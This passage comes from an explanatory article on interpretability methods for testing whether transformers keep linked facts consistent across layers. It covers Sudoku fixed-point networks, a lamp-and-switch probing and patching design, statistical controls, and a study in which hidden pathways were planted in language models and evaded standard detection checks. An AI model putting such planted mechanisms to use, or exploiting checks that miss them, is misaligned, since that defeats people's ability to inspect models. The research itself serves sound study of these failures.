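This design guarantees that a fixed point exists. The possible states form a closed, bounded and convex set, and by Brouwer's theorem any continuous function from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The theorem holds for any weights, so it can't guarantee that the fixed point is correct or unique, or that the iteration reaches it. A network that predicted 5 for every blank would also have a fixed point.

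The model has about 7 million parameters and solved 95.1% of 422,786 test puzzles in a single run of up to 35,000 steps. The best comparable model, from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026), solved 94.2%. Daulbaev and colleagues took that figure from the earlier paper and trained their model differently, so the small gain may not come from the new kind of state.

Movahedi and colleagues stop their model when its state changes little, but this doesn't mean that it has reached a fixed point. Daulbaev and colleagues ran it on 1,000 puzzles, and it solved 89% of them. One more application of the network would have changed the final state by about 3% of its length in the median case, and by at least 0.1% in every case. A correct answer therefore doesn't require a settled state. A settled state doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since the geometric model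 ended a few puzzles with grids that were stable but wrong. That model got 4.9% of the grids and 3.1% of the cells wrong, so the average failed grid had more than half of its cells wrong.

To build in the rules of Sudoku, Daulbaev and colleagues required the final probabilities of each digit to add up to 1 in every row, column and box. This barely changed accuracy, which was 94.99% on a sample of 23,680 puzzles, compared with 94.95% without the requirement. Probabilities can meet this requirement without singling out an answer. On an empty grid, for example, a probability of 1/9 for every digit in every cell satisfies all the sums.

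### What carries over to language models

Of these results, the counterexamples apply best to language models. The puzzle networks are trained on the correct answer at many stages, and every correct answer is fully consistent, yet some of the networks settle on contradictions. Ordinary language models are not trained this way at their intermediate layers, so there is even less reason to assume that their states must be consistent once they stop changing. However, the frequency of false fixed points in Sudoku is weak evidence about language models.

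Most language models apply each layer only once and have a causal mask, so even a looped network that repaired every conflict in a puzzle wouldn't show that a GPT-style model can revise an earlier position. The puzzle networks are also tiny and learn one task at a time, usually with a single correct answer. Ge and Liao note that natural language may have no single correct state to converge toward, and leave open whether the approach will work there.

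A transformer can also check rules without a loop. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Some heads in its middle layers attend mostly to a single row, column or box, lowering the scores of digits already there and raising the scores of missing ones. Such heads can help the model avoid a new conflict, which is different from repairing an existing one. The result also comes from a single model trained only on Sudoku.

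Daulbaev and colleagues tried their method on language. They trained a causally masked model with 201 million parameters, in which the state at each position is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. On a test of easy science questions, accuracy was 32.0% after one step, 28.4% after eight, 49.5% after 16 and 51.9% after 24. Here even the average didn't improve steadily, perhaps because the first 16 steps received no direct training signal and only the last eight did. Daulbaev and colleagues caution that the scores don't show whether the state had reached a fixed point.

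## How to test for enforced consistency in a language model

An experimenter can write prompts that list explicit constraints, like the rules of Sudoku, which ordinary text doesn't provide. If a prompt says that a lamp is on exactly when its switch is up, the model's encoding of the lamp either fits its encoding of the switch or contradicts it. Prompts like this can test all five claims from the first section.

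### One design for five claims

Several measurements below use probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as whether the switch is up, from a state.

| Claim | Prediction | Measurement | Main control | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental updates | Each contribution is short compared with the stream | Length of the contribution divided by length of the stream, for each token | The same ratio in an untrained model | Many contributions are about as long as the stream |
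| Refinement | Each layer improves a score chosen in advance | Loss on the correct answer after each layer, prompt by prompt | A second lens with different assumptions | The loss rises or stays flat at many layers under both lenses |
| Convergence across depth | Contributions die away toward the top | Absolute length of each contribution | Late layers moved to earlier places | Contributions stay long or grow again |
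| Persistence | A fact stays readable, and later layers protect it | Probe accuracy at later layers, and recovery after an experimenter weakens the fact | Random changes of the same length | Later layers erase the fact or fail to bring it back |
| Enforced consistency | When one fact changes, the other follows or later layers undo the change | Readings of both facts, and answers about both, after a patch | Random patches, and patches that keep the fact's value | The contradiction survives to the output |

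Convergence needs absolute lengths because a growing stream makes equal contributions look smaller and smaller.

The experimenter should choose the layers and thresholds on one set of prompts and measure the results on another, because testing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 chances to find an effect by luck. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Parameters to Answers*, which studied how Qwen2.5-3B recalls which continent a country is in. They built their measurements from six countries, chose the layers using three other pairs of countries, and tested that choice on 24 new pairs.

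### What the controls rule out

Running the same test on an untrained model shows how much of a result comes from the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social judgement in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, a simple probe could use the states of a BERT model with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive. Random layers scramble the words but preserve information about them, so the word "up" would stay readable too. Only the trained model's margin over the random ones counts. If it scores higher than each of 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper calls this test easy to pass and suggests adding narrower comparisons, such as resetting a single block or using a partly trained version of the model.

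Moving a late layer to an earlier position helps to show whether it writes little because the state has settled or because its weights are small. If the layer still writes little there, small weights are the likelier explanation. The experimenter should choose a move that the model tolerates, which can be found by swapping pairs of layers and measuring the damage, as *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) does for several models.

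Random perturbations show whether an edit works because of its direction or only because of its size. If the edit adds a vector Δ to the state, the control adds

Δ_random = ‖Δ‖ · ε/‖ε‖

where ε is a vector of random numbers. Wei and colleagues generated eight such controls for every edit. They also checked which vector the software had actually written, because some of their edits were so small that a 16-bit number format rounded them to zero.

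The comparison should count only the change that the claim predicts. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, averaged a model's states across questions that it had given the same answer, such as "Argentina". For wrongly answered questions, Rana shifted the state by the difference between the average for the right answer and the average for the wrong one. In late layers, this produced the right answer in 83–97% of cases, depending on the model. Random shifts of the same length changed the reply in 14–34% of cases but gave the right answer in only 2–4%. Counting every changed reply would have made the random shifts look much more effective. Rana also used a stricter control, a shift toward a third answer, and the models usually gave that third answer.

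Reading a model's states with a second method can change how a result looks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions whose state lay closest to the average state for the model's own answer jumped from 32% to 71% in a single layer. Rana notes that trained classifiers show no such jump. The claim that answers appear suddenly therefore depends on the method, and a study that used only one would not reveal this.

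Most lenses read one position at a time, but consistency concerns relations between positions. *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) links each token to the earlier token with the most similar state and compares the resulting tree with trees from shuffled text. This measures similarity between positions rather than compatibility, so it can't replace reading the two facts separately.

### How an average can hide a jump

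Suppose that four prompts each start with four conflicts between their facts. The model resolves all of a prompt's conflicts in a single layer, but that layer is different for each prompt.

| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
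| Mean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No prompt ever has 1, 2 or 3 conflicts, so the mean's fall of exactly one conflict per layer gives a false impression of steady refinement. The puzzle networks in the previous section did the same, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this effect in training, where a smooth overall loss can hide abilities that each appear abruptly.

Psychologists have faced this problem with learning curves, and *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) traces warnings against averaging over individual animals back to the 1930s. One remedy is to align each curve at its own jump before averaging. For the four prompts, the aligned mean is 4 at every layer before the jump and 0 at every layer after it.

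Aligning results at the jump can also introduce bias. If an experimenter defines the jump as the first layer with no conflicts, every earlier layer must have at least one, so noise in a gradual decline can look like a small jump. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, measured this bias by simulating learners whose true improvement they knew. People learning a rule went from about 55% to 96% correct at their jump, and the simulations showed that almost none of that rise came from the alignment. A study of layers could run the same kind of simulation, or locate the jump with one wording of a prompt and measure its size with another.

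### Two linked facts

A test for enforced consistency can use 1,000 prompts such as "The hall lamp is on when its switch is up and off when it is down. Mia set the switch to up. She looked at the lamp." Half of the prompts say that Mia set the switch to "down" instead. Half of each group also reverse the rule, so that the lamp is on when the switch is down. Without the reversal, a probe for the lamp's state could succeed just by detecting the word "up". *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical categories may similarly only recognize individual words.

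One probe reads the switch at the word "up" or "down", and another reads the lamp at the final "lamp". All the results in this example are invented. Suppose that at some layer each probe is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two readings should fit the rule in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of prompts. The second term is there because two wrong readings also fit each other. If the switch is up and the lamp is on, the readings "down" and "off" are both wrong but still obey the rule. Now suppose the readings fit in 90% of prompts.

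| Number of prompts | If errors are independent | Observed (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings right | 640 | 750 |
| Both readings wrong | 40 | 150 |
| Exactly one right | 320 | 100 |

Most of the prompts in which one probe errs are now prompts in which both do, so the errors depend on each other. A standard way to express the strength of this dependence is Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

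κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that for two classifiers with equal accuracy, kappa equals the share of responses one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it gave the rest independently. In the example, that share is 69%. This is a way to interpret kappa, not evidence that one position copies from the other.

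The 90% agreement can't be interpreted without knowing the probes' accuracy. If each probe were right 95% of the time, independent errors alone would give 90.5% agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) points out that accuracy also limits how high agreement can go. If one probe is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their readings can agree on at most 70% of prompts. The number of prompts matters too. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for kappa spans about 0.2. They estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing trials at random from the data and recalculating kappa. The same method would work equally well for prompts.

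The two probes' errors can also be correlated because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose both probes were always right on half of the prompts and right 60% of the time on the other half. Each would have an overall accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent within each half, their readings would fit in 76% of prompts, compared with 68% if their errors were independent across all prompts.

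More importantly, both positions may get their information from a common cause. Heads at "lamp" could read the word "up" in a low layer and compute the lamp's state from it, while higher layers at "up" separately represent the switch. If the low layer misrepresented the word, both would be wrong together. With a common cause like this, changing the higher-layer representation of the switch would not affect the representation of the lamp, so the experimenter has to change one of the facts to rule it out.

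### Patching one fact

Each prompt has a twin that differs only in whether it contains "up" or "down". To patch the switch, the experimenter records the state at "down" in one layer of the twin's run and inserts it at "up" in the same layer of the original run.

The switch comes before the final "lamp", so the causal mask allows the lamp's state to change in response to the patch. The state at the switch's position can't return to "up", because it depends only on the patched state and on earlier words. Those words are the same in both prompts, so after the patch the position goes through exactly the same states as in the twin prompt. Patching the switch can therefore test whether a change spreads but not whether the model undoes it.

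To test whether the model undoes a change, the experimenter patches the later fact instead, inserting the twin's state at "lamp". Heads at that position can still read the original switch and could use it to correct the lamp. The switch can't change to match the lamp, because it comes earlier in the text.

| Patched fact | Later readings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, from up to down | Switch down, lamp off | The lamp's state depends on the switch's, and the change has spread |
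| Switch, from up to down | Switch down, lamp on | The contradiction remains at these positions |
| Lamp, from on to off | Switch up, lamp on | Later layers have pulled the lamp back |
| Lamp, from on to off | Switch up, lamp off | The contradiction remains at these positions |

Imperfect probes blur these outcomes. In the invented data, the readings disagree in 10% of prompts even before the patch. Suppose a patch flips the reading of the switch every time and the reading of the lamp in a share q of prompts, whether or not the readings fitted before. They will then fit in

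0.9 · q + 0.1 · (1 − q)

of prompts. If they fit in 58%, q is 0.6, so the lamp followed in 60% of prompts.

The layer of the patch matters as much as its position. A patch before the first layer changes the word itself, so the lamp should follow as reliably as it does in the twin prompt, which makes this a useful check of the setup. At higher layers, the lamp's position has had more layers in which to read the old value. If the lamp follows in 90% of runs after a patch at layer 3 but in 5% after one at layer 15, the model computes the lamp's state once and doesn't update it to keep the two facts consistent. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* found a similar dependence on depth when it replaced part of a reasoning rule in GPT-2. The answer usually changed with the rule if the replacement was in an early layer, but rarely if it was in a late one.

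Patches to the lamp have the opposite problem. In low layers, the model may not yet have written anything about the lamp at that position, so the twin's state is almost the same as the original. If the probe later reads "on", the model has computed the fact for the first time rather than restored it. These patches are informative only at layers where the probe can already read the lamp's state.

If the lamp returns to its original value, the experimenter still has to find out why. If later layers only pull it toward the more typical state, they will restore "on" but not "off", or the reverse. A balanced set of prompts would reveal this. The experimenter can also patch both the switch and the lamp. If the lamp then stays at its new value, the earlier correction came from the switch's position. If it still returns to its original value, the information may have come from a word between the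 two that already held a copy of the old value. To find the layers involved, the experimenter can use a local test from Csordás and colleagues, which removes a layer's contribution from the input of a later layer without passing the change on to the layers above. If the later layer's output changes, that layer depends directly on the contribution.

Each direction of change also needs its own baseline. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled the same prompts repeatedly from Qwen2.5-1.5B and patched states between runs with correct and incorrect answers. At the best of 28 layers, patching a state from an incorrect run into a correct one produced an incorrect answer in 87.5% of 24 trials, while the reverse patch produced a correct answer in only 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that the model falls into errors more easily than it recovers from them. But the study has controls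 only for correction, so it gives no unpatched error rate to compare with the 87.5%. New samples without a patch were correct only 10.4% of the time, which suggests that these prompts may often lead to errors anyway.

The last step is to check whether the contradiction reaches the output. The experimenter asks "Is the switch up?" and "Is the lamp on?" in separate runs with the same patch. Because of the causal mask, the question can't change the states before it, so both answers come from the same patched text. If the answers are incompatible more often than in unpatched runs, the contradiction has reached the output. If the states at "up" and "lamp" still contradict each other but the answers are compatible, attention heads at the question have probably recomputed the lamp's state from the rule and the switch. Heads can bypass a wrong reading of a garden-path sentence in a similar way.

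Wei and colleagues also measured later states and answers separately. They isolated the part of the state that distinguished, for example, a question about Kenya from one about China, and reversed it. This changed both the continent represented in later layers and the answer. The country was also readable in earlier layers, but reversing it there had no such effect. The experiment shows that a change to the country in a question can spread to the continent, but it didn't test whether the model would correct a mismatch between two facts.

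### What probes and patches can miss

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B while the model judged statements true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which features affected the probe and which affected the model's answer. On average over five repetitions, deleting features that affected both changed 10.5% of the answers, deleting the same number of features specific to the probe changed 5.9%, and deleting random ones changed 1.0%. In one comparison, the features specific to the probe moved its reading about five times as much as the shared ones did. In the lamp test, a patch could also flip the probe's reading without changing the information about the lamp that the model uses, which is one reason to ask the questions as well.

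Rana found the same gap across layers. Just before the layer where answers became clearly readable, the nearest average identified the model's answer for 28–35% of questions, compared with 6–8% after shuffling the answers. But shifting states toward the right answer at these depths almost never worked. In Llama-3.2-1B, even shifts of 44% of the state's length did no better than random ones. Rana suggests that the answer may reach that position only later and overwrite anything added before, but didn't test this.

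Probe accuracy is also hard to interpret. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes measuring how much a representation improves prediction over a simple baseline, as a fraction of the largest improvement the input allows. If a classifier that sees only the words identifies the lamp's state 60% of the time and perfect accuracy is possible, a probe with 80% accuracy achieves half of the possible improvement. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that failing to find information with a probe is weak evidence that it is absent, because a linear probe can miss information encoded in another form. If the probe's reading of the lamp stays the same after a patch, the model's representation of the lamp may still have changed in a way the probe can't detect.

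Patching avoids some of these problems but can create states that the model never produces itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Patching the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. This departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive, because the patch may then produce the expected answer by a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

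In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, then applied patches and checked which successes depended on the pathways. Looking for an unusual state at the patched position, the obvious warning sign, didn't work. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance, so the misleading patches tended to look more natural than the genuine ones.

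A better test restricts later neurons to the range of values they take in normal runs with the same answer. If the patch then has no effect, the effect depended on abnormal activity. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches failed this test. But the test detected at most 2.6% of planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal. Later components can also compensate for the restriction (self-repair), which makes the results less exact.

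How the experimenter chooses the patch also matters. When Liu and Chen searched for the direction that changed the answer most effectively, they often found the planted pathways. In the pronoun task, 81–100% of the search's successes depended on pathways that unusual activity in single neurons would have revealed. Inserting a whole state from a twin prompt, as in the lamp test, involves no such search, and the model produces the inserted state naturally.

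The combination of states is still unnatural, since in ordinary runs the lamp's position reads the same switch state that the patch has replaced. If the contradiction survives, the reason may only be that the model was never trained to handle this kind of mismatch. Contradictions written into the prompt, such as "Mia set the switch to up. The lamp was off", avoid this problem because such text does occur. But they have no single correct repair, since the bulb may be broken, in which case a good model should keep both facts.
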